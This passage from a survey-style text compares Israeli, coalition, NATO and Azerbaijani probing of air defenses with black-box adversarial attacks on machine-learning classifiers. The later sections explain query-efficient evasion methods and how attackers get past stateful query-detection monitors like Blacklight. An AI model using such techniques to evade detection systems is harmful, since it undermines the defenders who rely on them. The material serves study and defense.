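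The 1984 CIA memorandum would be the obvious place to check the two numbers, but censors removed most of its section on the air war, and the released text gives neither. An earlier CIA paper, *Escalation of the Israeli-Syrian Confrontation and the Soviet Reaction*, mentions the reported destruction of every Syrian site in the valley. Popular accounts sometimes give 29 batteries out of 30, which may include sites outside the valley or later attacks.

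The battery counts may differ mainly because they required different amounts of proof. Israeli planners wanted two separate confirmations that a battery was out of action, since smoke or a bad camera angle could mislead them. When Ivry stopped the attack, 13 batteries had met this standard. The other six had one confirmation each, and Israeli receivers no longer detected any radar signals from the area. But Clary writes that some crews had switched off their radars to save them. An intelligence officer could reasonably have reported either 13 or 19 batteries destroyed that evening. The magazine and Milstein both interviewed Ivry but gave different totals, so those interviews do not settle the count.

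Milstein's figure of 90 Syrian aircraft lost on the first day looks like a total for the whole campaign, since Ivry puts losses in the first battle at 26 and Clary puts them at 23. Another chapter in the Italian Ministry of Defence volume gives about 90 Syrian aircraft lost in three days of air combat and nine more lost to ground fire. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from whether writers count those nine.

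None of these sources gives the number of missiles the Syrians fired at decoys. The closest is Clary's "most of their available SAMs."

### What the probing contributed

The Syrians' own habits probably helped Israel more than the decoys did. A drone with a camera can photograph a battery in a known position without provoking it, and a crew that practices with its radar on reveals the frequency without any prompting. The five batteries that arrived late show that Israel did not need the sites to be fixed. They also show that it most needed constant surveillance, which worked whether or not the Syrians responded.

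Two weeks later, Syria moved more batteries into Lebanon, and a missile fired from inside Syria shot down an Israeli F-4. Syria hid the batteries in villages, so Israel tracked them with drones and waited for them to move into less populated areas. Ivry told the magazine that he believed Israel had caught three of the four batteries. Surveillance still worked against batteries that moved and hid, but the attack was slower. His account of this hunt does not mention decoys.

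Jamming is harder to separate from probing, because Israel had to know the Syrian frequencies before it could jam them. Ivry writes that the air force doubled the jamming and released twice as much chaff as its analysts had calculated it needed. This margin was sensible after the losses of 1973, but the attack might have succeeded even if the calculations had been quite wrong, so its success does not show how accurate they were.

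Better aircraft mattered most in the air battle. Syria sent its fighters up again about 20 minutes into the attack, along the same route each time. Israel jammed their radio links to the ground controllers who normally directed them. Israeli missiles could hit a fighter from any direction, and Clary writes that Israeli pilots knew the Syrian warning receivers covered only the nose and tail, so they attacked from the side. He does not explain how Israel learned this. Israel's score of more than 80 to nil is therefore little evidence of the value of drones or decoys, although the loss of Syrian radars in Lebanon did leave low-flying pilots without guidance. Clary, citing a 1983 study by Colonel Gordon Clarke and others at the US National War College, thought cheaper aircraft could probably have won control of the air too, but less effectively.

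In *On Target* (2018), Stephens treats the battle as the prototype of networked air warfare, in which commanders pass information immediately to the pilots who need it. This fits Ivry's emphasis on a complete system rather than any particular weapon. The decoys' main contribution may have been to keep Israeli crews alive. In *6 juin 1982 operation paix en galilee* (2025), the French defense research institute IRSEM describes Israel's aim as destroying the missiles without endangering its pilots. Israel could probably have destroyed most of the batteries without decoys by accepting some losses, but it is harder to see how it could have done so without knowing where they were.

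### What other countries concluded

The Syrians changed some of their habits quickly. By late July 1982, the CIA's photo analysts had found two SA-6 fire-control radars only 95 meters apart at a site near the Lebanese border. A battery would normally have one. If both transmitted together or in turn, an anti-radar missile might aim for a point between them and hit neither. Nobody had intercepted a signal from either radar, which suggested to the analysts that Syria wanted to keep Israel from learning the radars' distinctive signals. The analysts had seen paired radars at only this site.

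According to the 1984 memorandum, the Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons rather than the way they had used them. In a 1985 press report titled *Syrian rockets 'easy targets'*, the Israeli general Amos Lapidot still called their batteries exposed and poorly fortified.

Ivry later met a Czechoslovak general who had been studying in Moscow in 1982 and remembered the Soviet military's shock. He said the defeat convinced the Soviets that Western technology was superior. This is one man's memory, reported secondhand, but the Soviet air force took the war seriously enough that in 1983 its monthly journal published an assessment of the air battles, which Lambeth's RAND report evaluates. The Soviet Union also sent Syria new radars, an automated system to link its air defenses, and long-range SA-5 missiles with Soviet crews. American intelligence thought Moscow mainly wanted to repair its relations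 with Syria, so the shipments are weak evidence of what Soviet air defense planners had concluded.

In the West, the battle eased the fear that modern air defenses had made fighters obsolete. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Wars of Eighty-Two* says the main lesson was the value of better training and leadership, especially when combined with advanced weapons. Clary thought future attacks on missile sites would probably need a single plan combining jamming, drones, decoys, chaff and anti-radar missiles. He also reported that the Israelis warned against generalizing from a small war in which they had more aircraft, held the initiative and knew where the missiles were. The American agencies agreed that Israel had drawn few major lessons from the war, and doubted that some of its tactics would suit open warfare on the Golan Heights.

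## How defenders learned to withhold their responses, 1991–2020

In January 1991 the United States and its allies used decoys against a much larger network than the one Israel had attacked in the Bekaa Valley. Iraq had invaded Kuwait the previous August, so the coalition had five months to study Iraqi air defenses before it began bombing. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes reconnaissance flights along the Saudi border and technical data from the French, who had built KARI, the computer system that linked Iraq's defenses. From September, coalition aircraft regularly flew the same tracks so that the traffic on the first night of the war would look familiar to Iraqi radar operators. General Buster Glosson, who commanded the American fighters, later wrote that the Americans knew the system so well "we could have built it ourselves", according to Air & Space Forces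 Magazine's *Desert Storm*.

### Bait for Iraqi radars

The Air Force's main decoy was the BQM-74C, a 12-foot drone that Northrop had developed as a practice target for the Navy. The Air Force acquired and converted 44 of them, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*. Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) explains that the launch crews came from a training unit for nuclear cruise missiles, which the United States was giving up under a treaty with the Soviet Union. On the first night they launched 37 drones, mostly in groups of three, and Iraqi fighters intercepted one group, according to the hobbyist site dstorm.eu. The drones bound for Baghdad flew about 300 miles and circled for 20 minutes. Navy aircraft released smaller gliding decoys called TALDs, more than 100 of them that night according to Wikipedia's *ADM-141 TALD*, a weak source.

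The U.S. Air Force survey describes a strike that began 40 minutes after the first attacks of the war. The plan called for 43 crewed aircraft and six BQM-74 drones. South of Baghdad, the drones prompted Iraqi operators to switch on their radars. Aircraft then jammed the radars, which made them more vulnerable, presumably because the operators had to transmit for longer to find anything. Air Force crews fired 60 HARMs, the main American anti-radar missile. Farther west, Navy crews used TALDs in the same way and fired 51 HARMs.

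History on the Net quotes a Navy pilot named Fitzgerald, who remembered that decoys, bombs and cruise missiles had brought every missile system around Baghdad on line. Each HARM aircraft in that attack fired two missiles from positions chosen in advance and kept a third for any radar still transmitting, so most of the missiles were fired regardless of what the decoys revealed. The planners already had a good idea of where the radars were, but they needed the crews to be transmitting when the missiles arrived. The decoys served more as bait than as probes, although American receivers recorded the signals they provoked.

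Those receivers picked up much less radar activity after the strike. The survey does not attribute the drop to the decoys, because nobody could check the damage to every radar and the coalition had also bombed command centers and power plants that night. Iraq never fully rebuilt its electronic defenses, but individual batteries remained dangerous.

Iraqi crews soon began using their radars less. Observers on the ground reported aircraft by telephone. When a raid approached, crews switched on the radars of short-range missile batteries for about 15 seconds, apparently to measure its altitude, and anti-aircraft gunners used the reading to set the fuzes on their shells. Other crews launched missiles with little or no help from a tracking radar, and may have aimed some of them through optical sights.

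These habits made the radars harder to hit but the missiles much less accurate. General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm* (1991) that an Iraqi operator who kept his radar on for more than a few seconds would die. He compared guiding a missile this way to shooting a rifle while blinking. By his account, Iraq fired "thousands and thousands" of surface-to-air missiles and brought down about ten aircraft, probably by luck.

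### Serbian batteries that stayed silent

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from March 24 to June 9, 1999, to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists 3 SA-2 battalions, 16 SA-3 battalions and about 25 SA-6 batteries among the defenses. Israel had faced the same three types in 1973.

Serbian commanders behaved very differently from the Syrians of 1982. In *NATO's air war for Kosovo*, Lambeth (2001) describes reports that they had scattered their SA-3 and SA-6 batteries before the first strikes. Crews then kept their radars off most of the time, and some NATO officers worried that they were trying to lure aircraft down to altitudes where they would be easier to hit. SA-6 crews fired and drove away before NATO could respond. Serbian forces also set out dummy equipment for NATO to bomb.

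NATO aircrews fired 743 HARMs, according to the US Air Force Materiel Command. That is about 17 for each SA-2, SA-3 or SA-6 unit on the DVIDS list, although crews would have aimed some of them at search radars. Even a hit did not necessarily destroy a battery. The HARM's small warhead can wreck a radar vehicle but not the launchers parked around it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dealing With Air Defenses*.

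Many batteries survived, and according to the magazine, the number still working was unknown. This uncertainty helped the Serbs. A receiver cannot distinguish a radar that is not transmitting from one that has been destroyed, so NATO could not safely stop escorting its bombers with radar-hunting aircraft. These escort missions remained a sizable part of the daily flying schedule.

This restraint let most of the bombers through. The SA-6 batteries exchanged more fire with NATO than any other type, yet the Air Force Materiel Command credits them with no kills. According to a post on the forum DefenceTalk, which is weak evidence for the missile count, the defenders fired hundreds of missiles and brought down two aircraft. One was an F-117 stealth fighter, whose loss Lambeth calls a wake-up call for the US Air Force. A mostly silent defense could therefore still cause its enemy serious trouble,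 but it could not stop NATO from hitting important military and civilian targets.

### Old biplanes over Nagorno-Karabakh

In September 2020 Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region that Armenian forces held. Azerbaijan had modern Turkish and Israeli drones. It also sent Antonov An-2s, slow single-engine biplanes from the 1940s used for crop dusting, apparently so that Armenian crews would reveal themselves by firing.

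Video makes it fairly certain that Armenian forces shot some of these aircraft down. Fogel and Mathewson (2021) describe footage that Armenia released on the second day of the war, and Overt Defense's *Azerbaijan Reportedly Convert Ancient AN-2 Biplanes into Drones* (2020) counted about six recorded losses in the first week or so.

Sources agree less about who was flying the An-2s. An Armenian military spokesperson said on October 1 that nobody had ejected from one of the aircraft, according to Middle East Eye. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* mentions reports that Azerbaijan had fitted remote controls. Scramble's *Azerbaijani "unmanned" An-2 biplanes* repeats a Russian website's claim that a pilot took off, pointed the aircraft at Armenian positions, strapped the controls in place and bailed out. An aircraft flown that way would have been a much cruder probe than a remotely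 controlled one, which Azerbaijan could have steered past a suspected battery and turned around for another pass.

The evidence is weakest on what the biplanes achieved. A senior official told Middle East Eye anonymously that Azerbaijan had struggled to find Armenia's hidden S-300 long-range missile systems until it sent the An-2s. Israeli-made attack drones then destroyed the batteries. UAS Vision's *Azerbaijan Used Unmanned Antonov Decoys to Reveal Russian S-300s* repeats this account, so it is not independent confirmation. Azerbaijan's president claimed that Azerbaijan had destroyed seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and a radar, but CSIS says these numbers may be exaggerated.

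Azerbaijan might also have found many of its targets without bait. Most of Armenia's air defenses were obsolete, and Azerbaijan's Turkish drones flew too high for them. CSIS found that both armies often operated in the open with poor camouflage. One of the An-2 videos shows tracer rounds all around the aircraft, but gunners who aim by eye reveal their position without emitting a radar signal. Military Strategy Magazine criticized most articles on the role of drones in the war for offering opinions without data. The An-2s probably served as bait, but nobody outside the two armies can say how many radars they exposed.

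### Ways to keep a response hidden

Emission control rarely means turning off every radar, because someone has to notice the attack. A search radar well behind the front, or a line of observers, can keep watch while the batteries' fire-control radars stay off. Can Kasapoglu, a Turkish defense analyst, told Middle East Eye that Armenian crews, like Russian ones, would not activate their systems until they saw a threat on radar. This kind of rule protects a battery from an enemy who only listens for radar signals, but it does much less against decoys, because crews will respond to anything that looks like a threat. The commander can make the rule stricter, but then some real aircraft will also get through.

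Crews who have to transmit can do so briefly. Suppose, in round figures, that a pilot fires an anti-radar missile from 30 kilometers away as soon as a radar comes on, and the missile averages 600 meters per second. It takes 50 seconds to arrive, so if the crew shuts down the radar after 15 seconds, the missile has to fly the last 35 seconds without a signal. A HARM will continue toward the radar's last known location, but it can no longer correct its aim. Fifteen seconds is enough to measure a raid's altitude, as the Iraqis did, but too short for an older system like the SA-2, which was still receiving steering commands more than 20 seconds after launch.

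Moving a battery makes a prober's map outdated. This works well against a bomber whose crew is relying on that morning's intelligence, but it is little help against a HARM already in the air, which arrives before the battery's crew can pack up and leave. Air Power Australia considers mobility the main reason Yugoslavia's defenses survived, and reports that Russian strategists reached the same conclusion. However, a battery cannot defend anything while it is on the road, and a drone can easily spot a truck convoy.

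False emitters, which are transmitters that imitate a radar, may attract a missile, and they also spoil the enemy's records. An analyst can recognize the gap that silence leaves in those records, but a convincing false signal adds a battery that does not exist. North Vietnamese crews did something similar with real radars when they sent launch signals without launching. Dummy vehicles have the same effect on cameras, and *Strike Me Please* (Mitzer and Oliemans, 2021) describes the dummy missile systems Armenia had in 2020. An enemy with both cameras and receivers can compare what they record, so a dummy battery that never transmits is most believable when the real ones are silent too.

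Passive sensors, such as optical sights, heat-seeking missiles, and people with telephones, detect aircraft without transmitting. Range, darkness or cloud limits most of them. Iraqi crews fired illumination flares to see attacking aircraft at night. An optical sight also shows direction much better than distance, which may explain why the Iraqis still risked using radar to measure altitude. Serbia had roughly 10,000 shoulder-fired missiles, according to DVIDS, but these threaten mainly low-flying aircraft. In 1991 the coalition had shown how to avoid such weapons, by first suppressing the radar-guided missiles and then flying above 10,000 feet.

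### Modes saved for war

All of these methods limit what a defense does, whereas a reserve mode lets it do something new when it chooses. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff officially define wartime reserve modes as characteristics or operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures whose value depends on the enemy being unaware of them or misunderstanding them.

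The definition covers procedures as well as secret frequencies, so a new way of passing targets between two ordinary radars could qualify. It also covers features that the enemy has seen but misunderstood. For example, a defender could operate a radar openly at reduced power for years so that foreign analysts underestimate its range.

Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in 1987 that countermeasures tend to be "perishable" once the enemy has seen them, so specialists often save their best ones for a surprise. It noted that the Soviet Union had paid attention when American HARMs hit Libyan radars the year before, an example of how using a weapon in a small war lets a stronger enemy study it.

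How long a mode stays useful depends on how fast the enemy can record it, understand it, and change its own equipment. The last step became much faster during the 1980s. In 1980 American technicians needed two and a half hours to reprogram a jamming pod because they had to take it off the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 1991 they could do it on the aircraft in seven minutes. During the Gulf War, specialists wrote and flight-tested new software as they learned how Iraqi missile radars had changed. The analysis still took time, but a defender could no longer count on a surprise lasting for most of a war.

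### The cost of saving it

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to decide when to use a reserve mode. Suppose a defender fires ten missiles a night, each with a 5% chance of hitting in the ordinary mode and 30% in the reserve mode, and the enemy needs three nights to adapt. Over those three nights, the reserve mode brings down nine aircraft on average, compared with 1.5 in the ordinary mode. If nothing else changes, the gain is the same whenever the defender switches modes, so it should save the reserve mode for the raids it most wants to stop.

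If the enemy destroys a fifth of the defender's batteries each week while the defender waits, the defender fires fewer missiles and the gain falls to 4.8 aircraft after two weeks. The best time to use the mode may therefore be the first night, when the defender knows least about what the enemy intends.

The calculation also assumes that the mode works. Engineers can test it in a shielded room or a simulator, but these tests do not include a real enemy's jamming or a frightened crew. Faults can appear late even in equipment that is not kept secret. The US Air Force ordered the ALQ-184 jamming pod in 1982, found a problem with one part during operational tests, and did not complete satisfactory testing until late 1990. If there is an even chance that an untried mode will perform no better than the ordinary one, the expected gain of 7.5 aircraft falls to 3.75.

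Crews also have to know how to use a secret mode. In 1991 the US Air Force generally left each aircraft with the jamming pods it already had, even when better ones were available elsewhere. Colonel Robert Walsh, who worked on buying this equipment, explained that aircrews were not used to flying with other pods and maintenance crews were not used to fixing them. Crews would have the same problem with a mode they first switched on in the middle of an attack. A commander can train a few trusted crews in secret, but then only those crews can use the mode well when the war starts. Training everyone means more transmissions for an enemy to intercept and more people who could give the secret away.

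## How computer scientists learned to attack a model through its answers, 2005–2026

Spammers also have to get past a defense they cannot inspect. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spammer can study one by opening an account it protects, sending it messages and checking which ones arrive. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues worked out how a spammer would best disguise a message, but assumed the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and asked how many test messages the spammer would need.

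Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. Each change to the ideal sales pitch makes it less effective. The spammer wants the most effective version that gets through, or one nearly as effective, and does not have to reconstruct the whole filter to find it.

Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and block the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the features are numbers the attacker can adjust, the attacker starts with a blocked input and a permitted one, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the classifier stops blocking it. The last feature changed must affect the result, so the attacker adjusts it to find an input just below the threshold, then tests how far each of the other features has to move to cross it. This gives the relative weights. If changing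 each feature carries a penalty, the disguise with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the most weight relative to its penalty. The number of queries grows fairly slowly as features are added.

Words in an email are either present or absent, which makes the problem harder. Even determining whether a particular word matters is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of notoriously difficult search problems. When every change counts equally, however, Lowd and Meek could guarantee a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

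Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. At least half of the disguises changed no more than 17% more words than the minimum needed. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a single word that changed the answer. They thought a real spammer could probably fix this by starting from a different pair of messages.

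"Adversarial Learning" (2005) left open several questions that matter more for radar than for email: what an attacker could learn by passive observation when test queries are too expensive, how well the method would work if the classifier's answers were noisy, and whether an attacker's findings would still help after the defender retrained the filter.

### One line and many directions

Along a single line the search is easy, because the attacker can keep halving the possibilities, as in the graded radar trials. If 1,000 small steps lead from an input that a classifier detects to one that it does not, ten correct yes-or-no answers locate the boundary to one part in a thousand. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the general rule, which is

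queries = log₂(G / η), rounded up

where G is the length of the line and η is the precision the attacker wants. Ten more queries improve the precision about a thousandfold.

But the attacker wants the smallest change that escapes detection, and the nearest point on the boundary probably lies in some other direction. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 adjustable numbers. With so many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. If the boundary is roughly flat, a random line that reaches it typically does so at several hundred times the shortest distance. Ten queries would locate the boundary on that line very precisely, but a change that large would obscure the picture with noise.

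Nelson and colleagues worked out how many directions an attacker has to try. They considered classifiers whose detected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two detected inputs never leaves the region. If the attacker wants to minimize the sum of the changes to each feature, it is enough to search up and down along each feature separately. Twenty features give 40 lines, or about 400 queries at ten per line. Inputs with the same total change form a diamond whose corners lie on those lines. If the classifier detects all the corners, it also detects everything inside the diamond, because the detected region is convex.

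If the cost is straight-line distance, inputs of equal cost form a sphere instead. A sphere bulges out beyond any flat-sided shape that the attacker can build from a modest number of detected points, so those points no longer rule out a cheap escape somewhere in between. To get within a fraction ε of the smallest possible change with D features, the attacker needs in the worst case at least

((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

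queries. For a result within 10% of the best, that is about 1,100 queries with ten features and about 7 million with twenty. Attacks on real image classifiers, which have thousands of features, need far fewer queries than this formula would suggest. They do not guarantee a result close to the best one, and real boundaries are presumably less awkward than the worst case.

### Training a surrogate from the target's labels

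An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input affect a model most. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got much of this benefit without such access by training a surrogate model to stand in for the target. In this method, called a transfer attack, the attacker designs inputs that fool the surrogate and then uses them against the target.

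The researchers attacked a neural network that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted. It recognized handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy and returned only a label. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the target label them and trained a first surrogate on those labels. For each image, they calculated which small change would most affect the surrogate's output, applied it to make a new image and had the target label that one too. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds brought it to 6,400 images. They had also tried using random noise to choose new images, but a surrogate trained that way failed to learn.

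The finished surrogate was a poor copy, recognizing only 67% of test digits, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the images designed to fool the surrogate. Starting the surrogate's training with 150 images from a standard test collection raised this rate to 84.24%. Both figures are for fairly heavy changes, up to 30% of the brightness range at every pixel, though a person could still read the digits. For traffic signs, the rate ranged from 64% to 69%.

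The researchers also tried nine network designs for the surrogate against their own digit classifier, and transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%. They considered the effect of the design limited, but the difference seems large for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

An attacker needs to query the target only while training a surrogate, and can then use the surrogate to design any number of fooling inputs. However, the training needs realistic examples to start from. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) also pointed out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that nobody had yet shown that this kind of synthetic training worked beyond simple images such as digits, where members of a category look much alike.

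### Following the boundary with labels alone

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, needs no surrogate. It starts with an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually moves it toward the original picture. The attacker's program tries a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and then a small step closer. It keeps the change if the model still gets the image wrong and undoes it otherwise. It adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them succeed. Eventually the image looks like the original to a person, but the model still misclassifies it.

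A single label carries little information, so the attack takes many queries. Against ResNet-50, a widely used network for recognizing photographs, the program needed 1.2 million on average before it stopped improving. A white-box attack called DeepFool reached a similar result with 7 evaluations of the model and 37 gradient calculations. Many of the 1.2 million queries made refinements too small for anyone to see. In one example, about 10,000 queries were enough to produce a picture that people clearly saw as a cat but the model still labeled a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models that identified brands and celebrities, although these were harder to attack and some altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

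*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how much harder an attack becomes when the model returns less information. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees a probability for every category but can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few categories, and in the label-only setting, no scores at all. The attacker had the demanding goal of making a photograph classifier give one particular wrong label without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range.

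When the attacker could see all the probabilities, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker saw only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, success was 90% and the median was 2.7 million. Hiding the scores multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200.

The label-only attack adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the model still returns the desired label. An image well inside a category keeps its label under more noise than one near the edge, so the count serves as a rough substitute for the missing scores. But each estimate takes many queries.

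Fooling a model with a physical object takes even more queries because a sensor rarely sees the object twice from the same angle. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of this work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made ten images that usually still fooled the model when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way. Each took an average of 3.78 million queries, compared with 24,780 for images not designed to withstand rotation. The attacker could see the model's probabilities in both cases, but was allowed to change the pixels twice as much in the images designed for rotation.

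Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of label-only queries by learning from the steps that the Boundary Attack throws away. Their program first finds a point x on the boundary by halving. It then tries B small steps of length δ in random directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and records φ = +1 if the model is fooled and −1 if it is not. The estimate

direction ≈ (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

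points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region where the model is wrong. A failed step contributes as much to this average as a successful one. The program moves in that direction, halves its way back toward the original picture and starts another round. The first round uses 100 random steps and later rounds use more. In the terms used for radar, each of these cycles is an adaptive round.

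On photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 1,000 queries were enough to fool the model in about 70% of cases without changing any pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. After 20,000 queries on larger photographs, forcing a particular wrong label still typically required changes about 13 times as large as forcing any wrong label.

Researchers have kept lowering the number of queries these attacks need. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured a median of 328 queries for RayS, an attack that alters pixels in rectangular blocks. *ADBA* (2024) described a label-only attack that uses fewer queries to decide which of two directions is better. It looks for one distance at which the model is fooled in one direction but not the other, so it doesn't need the exact distance to the boundary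 in either. The attack clearly outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six photograph classifiers. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, still describe label-only attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

| Source | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries | Success |
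|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | Label | Cheaply disguised spam | 9,000–261,000 (medians) | 72–84% |
| Papernot and colleagues | Label | Any wrong digit | 6,400 for all images together | 79% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All probabilities | Chosen wrong label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen wrong label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Label | Chosen wrong label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
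| Chen and colleagues | Label | Any wrong label, small photographs | 1,000 | About 70% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, testing RayS | Label | Any wrong label, larger photographs | 328 (median) | About 50% |

The fall from millions of queries to hundreds exaggerates the progress, because the later tasks were easier. Debenedetti and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running several attacks on the same network. When they measured the size of the change to the input one way, the Boundary Attack took 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump took 1,752. When they measured it another way, HopSkipJump took 3,591 and RayS took 328. Better methods thus reduced the count by a factor of about 3 in the first comparison and about 11 in the second. An attacker who has to produce a particular wrong answer, such as making a decoy look like a bomber, would probably need many more than 328 queries.

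### Queries before the final input

All these counts assume that the attacker can experiment before the real attack. Some attackers cannot, so Suya and colleagues make this the first question in their classification. For example, a malware writer may have no way to query the scanner on a victim's computer, and would then have to prepare everything on surrogates and send the result without any feedback.

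At the other extreme, an attacker may have the model on its own hardware, locked inside an encrypted part of the processor. The attacker cannot read the model's parameters but can query it without limit and without anyone noticing. An enemy that captured a missile battery with a working but sealed computer would be in this position and would probably learn more from the battery than from years of drone flights.

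An attacker who can make only a few queries can combine the two approaches. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, in which the attacker uses a surrogate to find a promising starting point or direction, then queries the real target to correct the surrogate's errors. In other hybrids, the attacker uses queries to improve the surrogate or to choose the best of several. An attacker who already has good data about similar systems can therefore use fewer queries.

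Suya and colleagues also found that researchers had neglected some settings, including the one in which a model returns scores for its top few labels. They built a better attack for this setting, but it did worse than existing attacks that use the label alone. An attacker could ignore the extra scores, so having them cannot be a disadvantage. The label-only attacks did better because researchers had worked on them more. Published query counts therefore reflect the attacks developed so far, and the true minimum could be much lower.

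### Counting the queries that raise an alarm

Most researchers counted every query equally, which makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. Clarifai, the company behind the commercial models that Brendel and colleagues attacked, charged at least $2.40 per thousand after a free allowance, according to Ilyas and colleagues, so a million queries cost about $2,400. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that this is the wrong measure for security systems. Someone who uploads a harmless photograph to a social network attracts no attention, but someone whose picture the filter flags as pornographic may lose the account. They therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

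cost = Q(total) × c₀ + Q(flagged) × c(flagged)

where c₀ is the ordinary price of a query and c(flagged) is the extra price of one that the system flags. When they ran existing attacks on a photograph classifier, half or more of the queries were flagged. For the Boundary Attack the share was 84%.

Their remedy comes from a puzzle about using a few eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. On the line of 1,000 steps, repeated halving takes ten queries, and about half of them raise an alarm. An attacker who starts at the undetected end and moves one step at a time raises at most one alarm but may need 999 queries. An attacker willing to accept two alarms never needs more than 45 queries. This attacker jumps many steps at a time until the first alarm, then returns to the last undetected point and moves one step at a time from there.

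How much this helps depends on how the attack uses its queries. RayS uses 64% of them to measure distances along a line, where the trick works well. A modified RayS cut alarms by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. At the least favorable of these ratios, the original 244 alarms and 84 unflagged queries would become about 116 and 286. The modified attack is then cheaper overall if each alarm adds more than about 0.6 times the price of an ordinary query.

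HopSkipJump uses more than 90% of its queries to test random steps on either side of the boundary, and roughly half of those inevitably land on the flagged side. Modifying the attack reduced alarms by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400. An attack that originally used about 800 unflagged queries would need at least 280,000 to avoid a few hundred alarms. Debenedetti and colleagues thought the modification worthwhile only if one alarm hurts the attacker as much as about 1,000 ordinary queries.

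A military prober would have to decide what counts as an alarm. If a radar tracks a drone and the crew thinks nothing of it, the prober has lost little. If the crew fires, or a commander notices a pattern and changes the radar's settings, that one probe could do the prober more harm than all the others together. The egg method also requires the prober to know which probes were detected, and a probe that draws no response may still have been detected.

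### Watching for suspicious sequences

An attacker who sees only the model's labels has to send many nearly identical inputs, and a defender who records queries can look for them. This is called stateful detection. The first such defense, from 2020, reduced each query to a short numerical description and flagged accounts that sent too many similar queries. An attacker could avoid it by spreading the queries over several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, compared fingerprints of small pieces of each input with those from all accounts' queries, so changing accounts no longer helped.

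Attackers then learned to make their queries look less alike. Some rotate or shift an image in ways that hardly affect the model's answer. In OARS, an attack from 2023, the attacker uses the defense's rejections as well as the model's answers. When Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that it was too similar to earlier ones and can work out how much random variation to add.

A defender can avoid giving this away by answering as usual or by returning a misleading answer. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tested whether withholding the rejection is enough. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train attacks that adjusted their search and their disguises together. These attacks got past Blacklight even when it withheld rejections. A defense they trained in a similar way withstood OARS. They concluded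 that defenders need to monitor queries as well as make the model itself more robust, but that attackers who adapt will get around any fixed form of monitoring.

Lee and colleagues found a weakness in Blacklight that takes much less effort to exploit. To save time, Blacklight compares only a sample of fingerprints, so an attacker can design queries that are nearly identical pictures with different fingerprints. Lee and colleagues' own defense uses secret random choices in the comparison, which makes such queries harder to design.

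Lee and colleagues' defense also checks how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers, so successive scores should be related. They expect the scores for ordinary surveillance video to vary independently, even though the frames look alike. This check lets the defense treat more queries as similar without causing too many false alarms. In their experiments, it detected up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of innocent ones. Another leading defense detected 97% but wrongly flagged 42%.

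A 6% false alarm rate is still high if attacks are rare. With one attack among a thousand innocent sequences, the defender would investigate about 60 false alarms along with the real attack. The assumption about video may also fail outside the laboratory. As a car drives toward a camera, the score for "car" probably rises from frame to frame, and the scores for an aircraft flying toward a radar would probably rise too.

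## Inferring what an adaptive radar is optimizing, 2019–2026

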